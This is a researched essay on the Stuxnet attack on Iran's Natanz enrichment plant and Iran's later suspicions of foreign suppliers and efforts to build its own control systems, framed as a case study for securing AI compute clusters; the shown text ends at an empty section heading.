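# How Iran tried to secure its strategic facilities after Stuxnet, and what this suggests about walled-off AI clusters

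## What did Stuxnet do, and what did it teach Iran?

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Its makers used it between about 2007 and 2010 to damage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. *Iranian cyber-activities in the context of regional rivalries and international tensions* (Baezner, 2019) dates its discovery to June 2010, when Iranian scientists sent VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, a computer that kept restarting. Most researchers attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally admitted it. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) accepts the attribution but warns that sources on the operation are opaque and selectively available.

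In the years after Stuxnet, Iran accused foreign suppliers of sabotage, set out to build its own control systems and a national computer network, and searched its nuclear programme for spies. Few states have tried for so long to protect strategic facilities from foreign equipment and espionage. Iran is therefore a useful case for studying how a state might wall off an AI cluster, a large group of networked chips that trains or runs AI models.

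### Centrifuges and the computers that run them

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and nuclear weapons need around 90. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed in a tall, thin rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade then had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and 18 cascades made up a module.

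Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, was fragile. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a German control-system consultant, traces it to an obsolete European design that the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by fitting a protection system with valves that cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate while the rest of the cascade kept running.

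Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and drive machines, controlled those valves and the motors. Operators watched the process through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which displays the data the controllers send it. Engineers wrote the controllers' code in separate engineering software on an ordinary Windows computer. Natanz used controllers from the German company Siemens, which Iranian officials later accused of helping the attackers. The engineering software for these controllers is called Step 7. An engineer connects a laptop to the controller by cable, loads the code and unplugs the laptop. The controller then runs on its own.

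The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, an arrangement known as an air gap. But for every change to a controller's code, someone still had to bring in a computer or memory stick from outside.

### The way in

The earliest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, when someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the American antivirus company Symantec, found that this version spread only by hiding in Step 7 project files, the folders in which engineers keep a plant's controller code. The 2009 and 2010 versions were much more aggressive, spreading also by memory stick and across local networks, and the later ones exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their direct route to the engineers' machines, or had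 never had one to the part of the plant they now wanted to reach.

Each copy of the worm kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Using 3,280 samples, Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case the worm infected its first computer only twelve hours after it was compiled. In 2014 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky identified the five as Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda Industrial Group, Control-Gostar Jahed and Kala Electric, according to SC Magazine's *First Stuxnet victims identified*. Foolad Technic and Behpajooh, both in Isfahan, develop industrial automation systems, according to Kaspersky's research site Securelist. Threatpost's *Stuxnet's First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz* reports that Kala Electric was probably Iran's principal centrifuge manufacturer. Goodin's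 *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (2014) summarises a book by the journalist Kim Zetter, who argues that the attackers probably chose the other four for their contract work at Natanz.

This evidence overturned an early account that the worm had escaped from Natanz. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that Symantec's Liam O Murchu concluded every infection began outside the plant. Langner adds that an infected controller could not infect a laptop because it held only the sabotage code. He thinks contractors carried the worm to their other clients, and it spread from there. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran.

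Researchers can still only infer how Stuxnet got into the plant. Symantec suggests, in a scenario it labels speculation, that a contractor or an insider, willing or unwitting, brought the worm in, perhaps on a removable drive. Later press reports say a recruited agent was responsible. Langner acknowledges that no outsider knows how many controllers at Natanz the worm reached.

### Two ways to break a rotor

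The worm looked for Step 7 on each new computer. If it found the program, it replaced the library file that carries code between the computer and the controller. The original file had 109 functions. The replacement passed 93 of them through and intercepted 16, including those that read and write controller code. An engineer who inspected an infected controller therefore saw its code without the worm's additions, and an engineer who loaded new code could load those additions along with it.

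The sabotage code also checked that it had found the right plant. The 2007 version read the labels engineers gave to valves and sensors, and looked for modules numbered A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades in each module and up to 164 centrifuges in each cascade. The later versions required at least 33 frequency converters (power supplies that set a motor's speed) made by Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran. The worm spread on other systems too, but did not interfere with their machinery.

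The 2007 version attacked the centrifuges' valves through a large Siemens controller that handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The code waited, typically for about a month, until enrichment was running steadily. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop to the plant's own control program and to the operators' screens. Meanwhile it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges, so the gas that kept flowing in could not get out. Symantec counted 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade, based on a disabled copy of the code in later versions.

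Rising pressure strains a rotor, and at about 100 millibars the gas turns solid at room temperature. Langner argues that the attackers meant to stop well short of that point and shorten the rotors' lives instead, since solid gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once and given Iranian engineers something obvious to investigate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says it is unclear why the attackers chose only six of the 18 cascades in a module, but also notes that limited damage would have aroused less suspicion.

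In 2009 the attackers began targeting rotor speed. A smaller Siemens controller ran the motors of each cascade. The new code monitored normal operation for about 13 days, then sped the motors up to 1,410 hertz (cycles per second) for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it spent 50 minutes slowing them to 2 hertz and bringing them back up to 1,064. It then kept alternating between the two sequences.

Stuxnet's frequency settings closely fit the IR-1 centrifuge. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the IR-1's nominal frequency as 1,064 or 1,065 hertz. At 1,410 hertz, the rotor wall moves at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium fails at about 440 to 450. The rotors may never have reached that speed, however, because the converters accelerated by only 0.3525 hertz per second, or about 317 hertz in 15 minutes. Starting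 from 1,007 hertz, at which Iran often ran its machines, they would have reached 1,324 hertz. The rotors may still have broken, because a rotor can also break when it passes through a speed at which it resonates.

Analysts disagree about how the speed attack stayed hidden. Symantec found that the worm recorded normal frequencies and replayed them to the monitoring software. Langner insists that only the valve attack used replay. He says the speed attack suspended the legitimate control code, so the controller's memory kept the last normal values and any screen would have continued to show them. In both accounts, operators saw a steady speed. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the speed change if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall.

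### How much damage?

The best public evidence comes from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, who count centrifuges at Natanz. Albright and colleagues, whose Washington institute works against the spread of nuclear weapons, tabulated the agency's figures. The trouble is clearest in module A26, the second that Iran installed.

| Cascades in module A26 | Enriching | Under vacuum only | With centrifuges disconnected |
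|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The eleven disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines, out of a peak of 8,692 installed at the plant. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) similarly reports that IAEA surveillance cameras showed Iran dismantling more than a tenth of its 9,000 centrifuges and then bringing in hundreds of new ones.

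The replacement is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as ten per cent of the machines could fail in an ordinary year, and a bad batch of parts might explain a cluster of failures in one module. The institute also could not confirm that Natanz used the converters the worm was designed to target. In December 2010 it concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence circumstantial and inconclusive. Iranian officials, who had good reason to play the matter down, admitted an attack but denied serious harm. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad spoke of problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of the nuclear programme, claimed that Iranian vigilance had stopped the virus before it did any damage, which is hard to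 reconcile with the inspectors' figures.

Whether the losses mattered depends on what one measures. Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was removing the machines, and stayed at the higher level for months. In a February 2011 update quoted by Dawn, Albright's institute concluded that the attack had not even delayed the build-up of the stockpile. Barzashka goes further, arguing that Stuxnet left Iran better off because it made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, and because the outside world relaxed, believing the programme had suffered a major setback (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*).

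The case for a real delay rests on the number of working centrifuges. The same update from Albright's institute found that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion and used up scarce machines. By the institute's estimate, which BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran’s nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports* cites, Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges and had already deployed 9,000. During 2010 the plant also needed more gas for each kilogram of product, which suggests it was running less efficiently, though nobody has tied this to the worm. Langner puts the setback at two years, a judgement about what Iran would otherwise have built. This is hard to reconcile with his own observation that Iran had about 5,000 centrifuges in reserve in the summer of 2010, more than it was operating. The figures support a modest delay in expanding the plant and no visible delay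 in accumulating enriched uranium.

### What Natanz depended on

How Stuxnet got into Natanz mattered to Iran's security officials at least as much as how many rotors it broke. The plant had an air gap and armed guards, and the government expected sabotage, but the worm still got in through four things the plant depended on.

The controllers, the engineering software and the Windows computers that ran the software all came from abroad, and Iran could neither inspect them fully nor easily replace them. Siemens had stopped selling controllers to Iran after the IAEA found that earlier purchases had probably gone to the nuclear programme, so any later ones came through smugglers. Equipment from Iranian suppliers could be foreign too. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet worm targets automated systems for frequency converters* says the Tehran supplier Fararo Paya probably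 assembled its converters from major foreign components or bought them whole.

The plant also depended on network connections, though none to the internet. Its computers exchanged files with one another and, by memory stick, with contractors whose offices were online. McDonald and colleagues describe how one updated copy of the worm that got inside an isolated network could update all the other copies there.

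The contractors' staff who made those exchanges had access to the plant for legitimate work and, as far as anyone has shown, didn't know what they were carrying. Langner points out that security planning had entirely overlooked such unwitting helpers, whom he considers far more important than the few insiders who turn malicious.

Finally, outsiders knew the plant in great detail. The attackers knew its labelling scheme, the shape of its cascades and the speed of its rotors. Langner believes they must have tested the code on a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas. Some of their knowledge could have come from stolen Step 7 projects, and some was visible in press photographs of control-room screens that Iran released in 2008. The IAEA is a less likely source than Iranian officials later suggested. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency did not know which frequency converters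 Natanz used and had never seen the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers.

Several Iranian bodies were responsible for addressing these weaknesses. The Atomic Energy Organization runs the nuclear programme, including Natanz. The Passive Defense Organization is a military body that protects infrastructure against attack and sabotage. The Intelligence Ministry, the main civilian secret service, hunts for spies. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force that answers directly to Iran's Supreme Leader, also hunt for spies through their own intelligence arm. The Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which the Supreme Leader set up in 2012, makes policy for the internet and the national network.

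At first, Iran had little ability to diagnose the attack for itself. A former member of its computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and followed the findings of foreign researchers. In November of that year, Ahmadinejad blamed "the software they had installed in electronic parts", a description that fits tampered components better than a worm on an engineer's laptop.

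## Were foreign suppliers to blame?

Ahmadinejad's remark leaves open how the software got into the parts. Iranian officials have repeatedly accused foreign suppliers, but their accusations tend not to distinguish between four possibilities. The maker may have knowingly sold Iran rigged goods. Spies may have infiltrated the maker, or a government may have compelled it to help, so that goods left the factory with a weakness that most of the staff didn't know about. Someone may have intercepted sound goods on their way to Iran and altered them. Or the product may have had unintended flaws, as complicated products do, and an attacker found them. The first three are supply-chain sabotage, which means tampering with a product before it reaches the buyer.

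A buyer needs different defences depending on whether a supplier cooperated with an attacker, had its shipments intercepted, or simply sold flawed equipment. A buyer can avoid a dishonest maker by choosing another, but the new maker's shipments may pass through the same ports and middlemen. Flaws need patches, which normally come from the maker. The three cases also leave different evidence. An intercepted unit won't match others of the same model bought elsewhere, whereas an ordinary flaw appears in every unit. Cooperation may leave nothing in the device that looks deliberate, so outsiders tend to learn of it from documents or former employees.

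### Crypto AG

Iran had reason to distrust Western suppliers long before Stuxnet. The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) uses an internal CIA history and a parallel German account to show that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the firm in 1970. They paid its founder, Boris Hagelin, about $5.75 million and hid the purchase behind a Liechtenstein law firm. Hagelin had been helping American intelligence since 1951, at first only by withholding his best machines from countries Washington had not approved.

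By 1967 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, had designed the entire inner workings of Crypto's first all-electronic machine. Such a machine scrambles a message with a long stream of characters that looks random. The NSA's stream repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. Crypto sold secure versions to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes break in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months.

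The owners later required these weakened designs to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if a customer did find something, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". A customer who found the weakness therefore could not have told from the machine alone whether the maker had put it there deliberately or by mistake.

Iran was Crypto's second-largest customer in 1981, after Saudi Arabia. During the war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on its machines, and according to the CIA history they could read 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's communications. The CIA was describing its own success and may have exaggerated these figures, but the ownership and the rigging are well established. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, reports that the inquiry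 confirmed that the CIA history is authentic. The inquiry also found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the firm and that it exported weak devices.

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, on a business trip to Tehran. Miller attributes the arrest to old suspicions. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan had revealed in a speech that the United States was reading Libyan messages, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* gives Iranian counter-intelligence less credit. The Iranians accused Bühler of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol, but never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that he was probably a random target, a bargaining chip for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over the murder of a former Iranian prime minister.

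Either way, Bühler did not know who owned the firm or that its machines were weak. Interrogators questioned him three times a day for nine months and learned the names of his Iranian contacts, which led to another 15 arrests. The BND secretly provided the $1 million bail, and he flew home in January 1993. At least half a dozen other countries cancelled or suspended their contracts with Crypto after he began talking to the press. Iran resumed buying from Crypto almost at once. Perhaps its investigators had found nothing, or it had no better machines to buy.

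The Swiss police did little better, though the factory was in their own country. In 1977 Crypto dismissed Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had apparently fixed the weakness in machines it had sold to Syria, and Frutiger complained to the authorities. According to Crypto Museum, the federal police quietly examined some equipment and found that the algorithms were not what they should be, but did not think this was enough to take to court. They investigated again after Bühler's return and closed the case in December 1994. Meanwhile, a Swiss military intelligence official had assured the CIA that he could keep any government investigation from finding manipulation.

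The parliamentary inquiry concluded that Switzerland should not buy encryption from abroad, since its authorities could inspect devices and influence their design only if the supplier developed and built them in Switzerland. But domestic production did not guarantee that devices were secure. In 2020 the broadcaster SRF revealed that Omnisec, a second Swiss firm, had sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, including the secret services.

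### Power supplies and aluminium tubes

Crypto's machines were for reading Iran's messages, whereas the equipment sent to Natanz offered a chance for sabotage. An article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center describes two routes the United States used. One was through the Tinner family in Switzerland, who supplied A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Court records from the family's prosecution showed that the CIA had recruited insiders to provide Iran with faulty goods. The other was to intercept shipments. According to the article, power supplies for Iran's centrifuges blew up in 2006, and it turned out that the United States had diverted and tampered with them before delivery.

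The evidence for the recruitment therefore comes from court records, but the article cites no document or named official for the tampering. Iran's own account offers even less evidence. Haaretz's *Iran Nuclear Chief* (2007) reports that in April 2007 Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, then head of the atomic agency, confirmed that some centrifuges at Natanz had blown up during enrichment, with damage of 10 to 20 per cent. His reported remarks did not mention power supplies, but he claimed that Iran had made all the centrifuges itself. That could be true of the rotors even if the electronics that powered them came from abroad.

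In a rival account in the Jerusalem Post, Evyatar (2010) describes an explosion in April 2006 in front of assembled scientists, engineers and generals, and says investigators traced it to tiny explosive devices that foreign saboteurs had fastened to the centrifuges. The account has thousands of centrifuges already running at Natanz, but a year later the IAEA confirmed only about 1,000 installed there, so its details are hard to trust. The tampered power supplies remain the more plausible explanation.

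The evidence for a later interception is stronger. In late 2012 American investigators discovered that an Iranian businessman was trying to buy special aluminium tubing, suitable for centrifuges, that the United States bans from export to Iran. Court documents show that agents swapped the tubes for lower-grade ones instead of stopping the shipment, as Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks* recounts. The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, mentions similar US action under President Donald Trump, involving faulty components in Iranian ballistic missiles, but only as an allegation.

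In the tubing case, nobody needed the original manufacturer's help. The buyer was breaking an export ban, so he could hardly ask the manufacturer to confirm what it had shipped or complain when the goods were poor.

### Did Siemens give away its code?

Iran mainly blamed Siemens because Stuxnet had reached the controllers at Natanz through the company's engineering software. In April 2011 Brigadier General Gholam Reza Jalali, head of the Passive Defense Organization, demanded that Siemens explain why it had "provided the enemies with the information about the codes of SCADA software", according to Reuters (2011). He wanted Iranian officials to take legal action. Siemens declined to comment to Reuters and did not reply to Computerworld.

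Jalali said Iranian investigators had traced the worm to the United States and Israel, and that it sent reports on infected systems to computers in Texas. Even if both findings were right, they would not implicate Siemens. He released no evidence, such as a document, payment record or testimony, that the company had knowingly helped. His organisation was responsible for defending the enrichment plants, so he had an interest in blaming foreigners.

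He did have some basis for the connection, though. Three months earlier, the New York Times had reported that Siemens worked with the Idaho National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, in early 2008 to find weaknesses in Siemens controllers. *More Clues to Stuxnet's Origin* (2011) quotes the passage. *Did a U.S. Government Lab Help Israel Develop Stuxnet?* (Zetter, 2011) summarises the suspicion that researchers at Idaho may have passed what they learned to Israel.

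Marty Edwards of the laboratory and Todd Stauffer of Siemens had described the work publicly at a conference for Siemens customers (*Control System Security Assessments*, 2008). According to their slides, Siemens had asked the Department of Homeland Security to test PCS 7, Siemens's package of controllers, engineering computers and operator screens, in order to improve the product and help American customers meet new security rules. Siemens was to ship a test system from Germany to Idaho Falls in May 2008. Testing would run from 1 July to 15 September, and Siemens would receive the final report in November.

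Some of the tests resembled what Stuxnet did. The testers were to try to break into the engineering computer, change the controllers' configuration from there and avoid detection. One lesson on the slides is that the engineering system "has the keys to the kingdom". The laboratory's wider programme also looked for cyber attacks that could cause physical damage. Its stated aim was to protect American plants, but anyone who wanted to attack a Siemens plant would have found the results useful.

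But the dates do not fit a simple account in which Idaho supplied the idea. The 2007 version of Stuxnet was already in circulation about eight months before testing was due to begin, and its makers had registered a control server for it in November 2005. McDonald and colleagues list two weaknesses in Siemens products that the worm exploited. Every known version, including the one from 2007, used a flaw that let a booby-trapped project folder make Step 7 run the attackers' file. Only the 2009 and 2010 versions used the other weakness, a default password in WinCC, Siemens's software for operator screens.

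The earliest of those later versions dates from June 2009, seven months after the Idaho report was due. The tests could therefore have helped with the later versions, though no public evidence shows that they did. The attackers also would not have needed the tests to find a default password. Edwards and Stauffer report that their assessments across the industry commonly found default passwords, some of which users could not change.

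According to Miller's account of Crypto AG, the BND had enlisted Siemens to advise Crypto on business and technical matters in return for five per cent of sales, and Crypto's managers often let their engineers believe that the strange algorithms came from Siemens. Siemens also declined to comment on this. This history is not evidence about Stuxnet, though an Iranian official who knew it could reasonably suspect Siemens of helping Western intelligence again. Siemens did cooperate with an American government laboratory, and the attackers did use flaws in its products, but these facts don't establish Jalali's assertion that the company deliberately betrayed Iran.

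### Explosives in the centrifuge platform

Versions of the charge that someone built explosives into equipment for Iran's centrifuges have come from both sides. In a 2021 television interview, Yossi Cohen, the outgoing head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, all but acknowledged that his spies had carried out two attacks at Natanz, in July 2020 and April 2021. According to an Associated Press report in The Independent, the programme described a saboteur who had supplied the marble foundation on which the centrifuges stood, with "an enormous amount of explosives" inside. The report does not attribute that description to Cohen.

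In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then an Iranian vice-president, made a similar claim. Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025) quotes him as saying that colleagues had bought a "centrifuge platform" for the Atomic Energy Organization and found explosives embedded in it. Iran International is an exile outlet hostile to the government, but it quotes him directly, and the Associated Press covered the same interview. Zarif did not give a date, name the seller or show a photograph, and the interviewer did not press him.

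The two stories may not be about the same object. Zarif said that Iranian staff had detected the explosives, while the Israeli programme presented its story as part of a successful campaign. If both describe one operation, at least one is wrong about how it ended. Both speakers also had something to gain, since a retiring spy chief benefits if Iran believes that any delivery might explode, and Zarif's story supported his argument that sanctions had made Iran less safe.

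Zarif's explanation still deserves to be taken seriously, because it does not require the manufacturer to have been complicit. He said that sanctions prevent Iran from ordering directly and force it to buy through several intermediaries, and that Israel can embed whatever it likes if it infiltrates even one of them. He compared the case with the attacks in Lebanon in September 2024, when about 5,000 pagers and 1,000 walkie-talkies belonging to the armed group Hezbollah exploded, killing at least 32 people and injuring more than 3,000. Israeli operatives appear to have planted the explosives after years of work through fake companies. That operation makes a rigged centrifuge foundation quite believable, but neither Cohen's programme nor Zarif produced evidence of one.

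### The routers at Isfahan

In April 2026, during a ceasefire in the war with the United States and Israel, the accusation shifted from industrial machinery to network equipment. Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, reported that a "significant" amount of American-made communications equipment had suddenly stopped working during an American attack on Isfahan province. *Iran Says U.S.-Made Network Devices Failed Simultaneously During Attack* (Arab Times, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists devices made by Cisco, Juniper Networks and Fortinet. Other coverage also includes MikroTik, a Latvian company.

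Fars inferred "deep-seated sabotage" inside the equipment because the devices failed during the attack, when Iran had no international internet access. Thubron's *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* describes two theories from Iranian media. Someone might have hidden malicious code in the firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and set it to run at a chosen time. Or someone might have taken control of the devices earlier, joined them into a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under one command) and activated it during the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes* adds a variant in which a satellite signal triggered the hidden code.

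The evidence consisted of unspecified field observations. Unnamed cybersecurity sources told Fars that Iranian laboratories would soon publish technical details and proof that the manufacturers had coordinated with Iran's enemies. The report did not identify the attack. Its photograph showed the wreckage of an American aircraft from an operation earlier that month, reportedly an attempt to rescue a downed pilot.

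If that was the attack, a preset timer is hard to believe. Iran's blackout began on 28 February, and nobody could have known before then when a pilot would need rescuing in April. Someone would have had to set the timer or send the command from inside the country, or through a connection that still worked. Most network routers have no satellite receiver, so a satellite trigger would usually need extra hardware. A laboratory could find that hardware by opening the case and comparing the device with one bought elsewhere.

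A simultaneous failure could also have ordinary causes. Bombing can cut or disturb the electricity supply, which makes every router on that supply switch off or restart together. If Isfahan's networks use a lot of Cisco equipment, many of the routers affected would be Cisco's. Damage to one important cable or exchange can also make many healthy devices look dead to an engineer monitoring them remotely. Fars would need to show how many devices failed, how many of the same model kept working nearby, and how equipment from other makers fared. Xinhua's account of the Fars report contains none of these figures.

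A real cyber attack would not prove the manufacturers guilty either. An intruder already inside a cut-off network can use ordinary flaws to attack the devices on it, as at Natanz. The blackout was also incomplete, because the authorities gave selected users limited access. The United States has publicly confirmed cyber operations against Iranian communications in this war but has not addressed the claim about Isfahan.

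Past security problems involving all four companies' products help explain why people took the accusation seriously. In 2014, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency had intercepted Cisco routers during shipping, installed surveillance implants and repackaged them. Cisco did not cooperate, and later shipped some equipment to decoy addresses to make interception harder. In 2015, Juniper found unauthorised code in its own firewall software that could let an attacker log in and decrypt protected traffic, which suggests that someone had infiltrated the company. Fortinet admitted in 2016 that older versions of its software contained a fixed password for remote access, and called this a management problem. In 2019, the security firm Tenable showed how an attacker could combine flaws in MikroTik routers to install a backdoor. Tom's Hardware describes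 all four cases. They make sabotage of network equipment plausible in general, but none of them concerns the devices in Isfahan.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a government body, promoted the Iranian claims as further proof of American backdoors. It has also repeatedly said that Washington invented Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against Western infrastructure that the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies attribute to China. SC Media's *Iran alleges US cyberattacks; China amplifies claims* points out that the Iranian claims also suit Beijing's portrayal of the United States as the aggressor in cyberspace and China as the peaceful party. China publicised the claims but added no evidence. Xinhua's dispatch was more careful than the centre and noted that Fars had not specified the attack.

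### Which suspicions hold up?

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The maker cooperated, under secret CIA and BND ownership | Documented |
| Goods from the Tinner network | The CIA recruited insiders among the suppliers | Documented in court records |
| Aluminium tubes, 2012 | American agents intercepted the goods | Documented in court records |
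| Power supplies, 2006 | The United States intercepted the goods | Plausible |
| Explosives in a centrifuge platform | Israel used a middleman or intercepted the goods | Plausible |
| Siemens and Stuxnet | Attackers exploited flaws in the product | Flaws documented, betrayal only asserted |
| Network devices at Isfahan, 2026 | Unknown | Bare assertion |

Iranian officials have been right that foreign intelligence services sabotage what Iran buys, but poor at publicly identifying who did it and how. In the Crypto case, where the manufacturer was working for the CIA, Iran arrested a salesman who knew nothing about it and then kept buying from the company. Iran's most public accusations of betrayal, against Siemens and the network companies, have the least evidence to support them.

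Most of the better-supported cases of sabotage of nuclear equipment also happened between the factory and the plant, and involved smugglers, recruited suppliers and diverted shipments. Blaming a famous manufacturer draws attention away from that part of the supply chain, which Iran's own buyers chose. It also makes domestic production look like a complete solution, but an Iranian factory that imports its chips, motors or power supplies through the same middlemen is still exposed to the same sabotage.

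## How far has Iran replaced foreign control systems?

Iranian officials hoped to avoid untrustworthy suppliers through indigenization, the replacement of foreign equipment, software or services with domestic ones. In December 2013 the defence minister, Hossein Dehqan, unveiled twelve Iranian products at a ceremony that Jalali of the Passive Defense Organization also attended. Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, reported in *Iran’s DM Unveils Cyber Products, Highlights Technology Progress* (2013) that they included an antivirus program called Padvish, a high-speed firewall, a system for controlling industrial operations, and an operating system meant to replace foreign ones in critical infrastructure. Five years later Jalali's organisation held its fifth exhibition of the domestic cyber defence industry, which included industrial control systems among its fields,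 according to the Arab defence magazine Al Defaiya (2018).

Exhibitions are weak evidence of what runs in the plants. A plant can have an Iranian product in one layer of its control system, such as the operator screens, and foreign products in all the others, down to the chips and firmware.

### What Iranian firms make

The most detailed public evidence is a list of projects from Ahar, a company in Mashhad that makes controls for power plants and refineries. Ahar (2024) wrote the list for foreign buyers, and Iran's consulate in Lahore has it on its website. The list is advertising, but it gives the plant and usually the foreign machine for each project, so a competitor or customer could check it.

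| Ahar product | What it does | Some of the buyers, with the foreign equipment on site |
|---|---|---|
| Ramyar | Controls and protects a turbine | Kazeroun power plant (Mitsubishi), Chamran oil transfer centre (Siemens) |
| Sanyar | Regulates a generator's magnetising current, and so its voltage | Isfahan power plant (Ansaldo), Sahand power plant (Shanghai) |
| Rastar | Frequency converter that starts a gas turbine by running its generator as a motor | Neka and Yazd power plants (Kraft) |
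| Ramona | Processor, input-output and communication modules for a Yokogawa control system | Abadan refinery, Khorasan Steel Company |
| Manyar | Fire and gas protection | Abadan refinery (Hochiki) |

The list has 23 entries for turbine controls. Nearly half are for 25-megawatt gas turbines, which are small for a national grid, but others are for 320-megawatt steam units. Ahar also claims 17 projects to fit overspeed protection, which shuts a turbine down when it spins too fast. Such a device could catch a speed attack like the one at Natanz, provided it takes its reading from its own sensor rather than from the controller it is supposed to check.

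MAPNA, the power-plant builder, works on a much larger scale. It credits itself with half of Iran's generating capacity and lists control and safety systems among its products. It says it went from contractor in the 1990s to licensed producer in the 2000s and "technology owner" in the 2010s. Its control-system subsidiary, MECO, began in 2004 with 12 experts and grew to more than 400 people, according to its entry in EtherCAT Technology Group's *MAPNA Electric & Control, Engineering & Manufacturing (MECO)*. EtherCAT is a German-developed standard for connecting controllers to drives and sensors. MECO calls itself both a manufacturer and an "integrator", a firm that assembles systems from components that other companies may have made. It doesn't say how much of its work falls into each category.

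Refineries and petrochemical plants mostly use distributed control systems, in which many controllers each run part of the plant and share a set of operator screens. An Iranian company told the news agency ANA that its own version had been in use for more than ten years and was running in over 20 such plants. ANA's *Iran-Made Smart Control System Installed in 20 Refineries, Petrochemical Plants* (2025) does not name the company or the plants. The company's marketing manager also claimed, without offering evidence, that it meets about 40 per cent of Russia's needs for the product. If the system is as complete as he described, the company must provide the engineering software and operator screens as well as the controllers, which would make it the most thorough replacement any Iranian company has claimed.

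There is less evidence about where the parts inside Iranian controllers come from. In *Iranian firm develops local generator control module, saving $2 million annually*, published by CISTC, an Iranian government science body, an Ahar manager says the Sanyar module was designed and built entirely by Iranian engineers. He puts its price at $60,000 to $70,000, against about $200,000 for a foreign one. At that difference, saving $2 million a year means selling about 15 units, so this is a small business. Neither he nor the other companies mention who makes the processors, memory and power electronics in their products. Iran is not known to mass-produce such chips, so an Iranian controller very probably contains imported ones, as Fararo Paya's frequency converters probably did. Buyers would then have as much trouble inspecting the chips as before.

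A domestic maker can gain the most from firmware, because a company that designs its own controller can write the firmware, read every line of it and change it without asking a foreign supplier. Ahar's turbine controls may well have this advantage. Its Rastar converters are a less useful guide to Iran's nuclear plants, because they start large turbines, which is a very different job from running thousands of small, fast centrifuge motors. Ahar does not say whether it makes or buys the gas detectors and speed probes for its protection systems.

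### Keeping foreign systems alive

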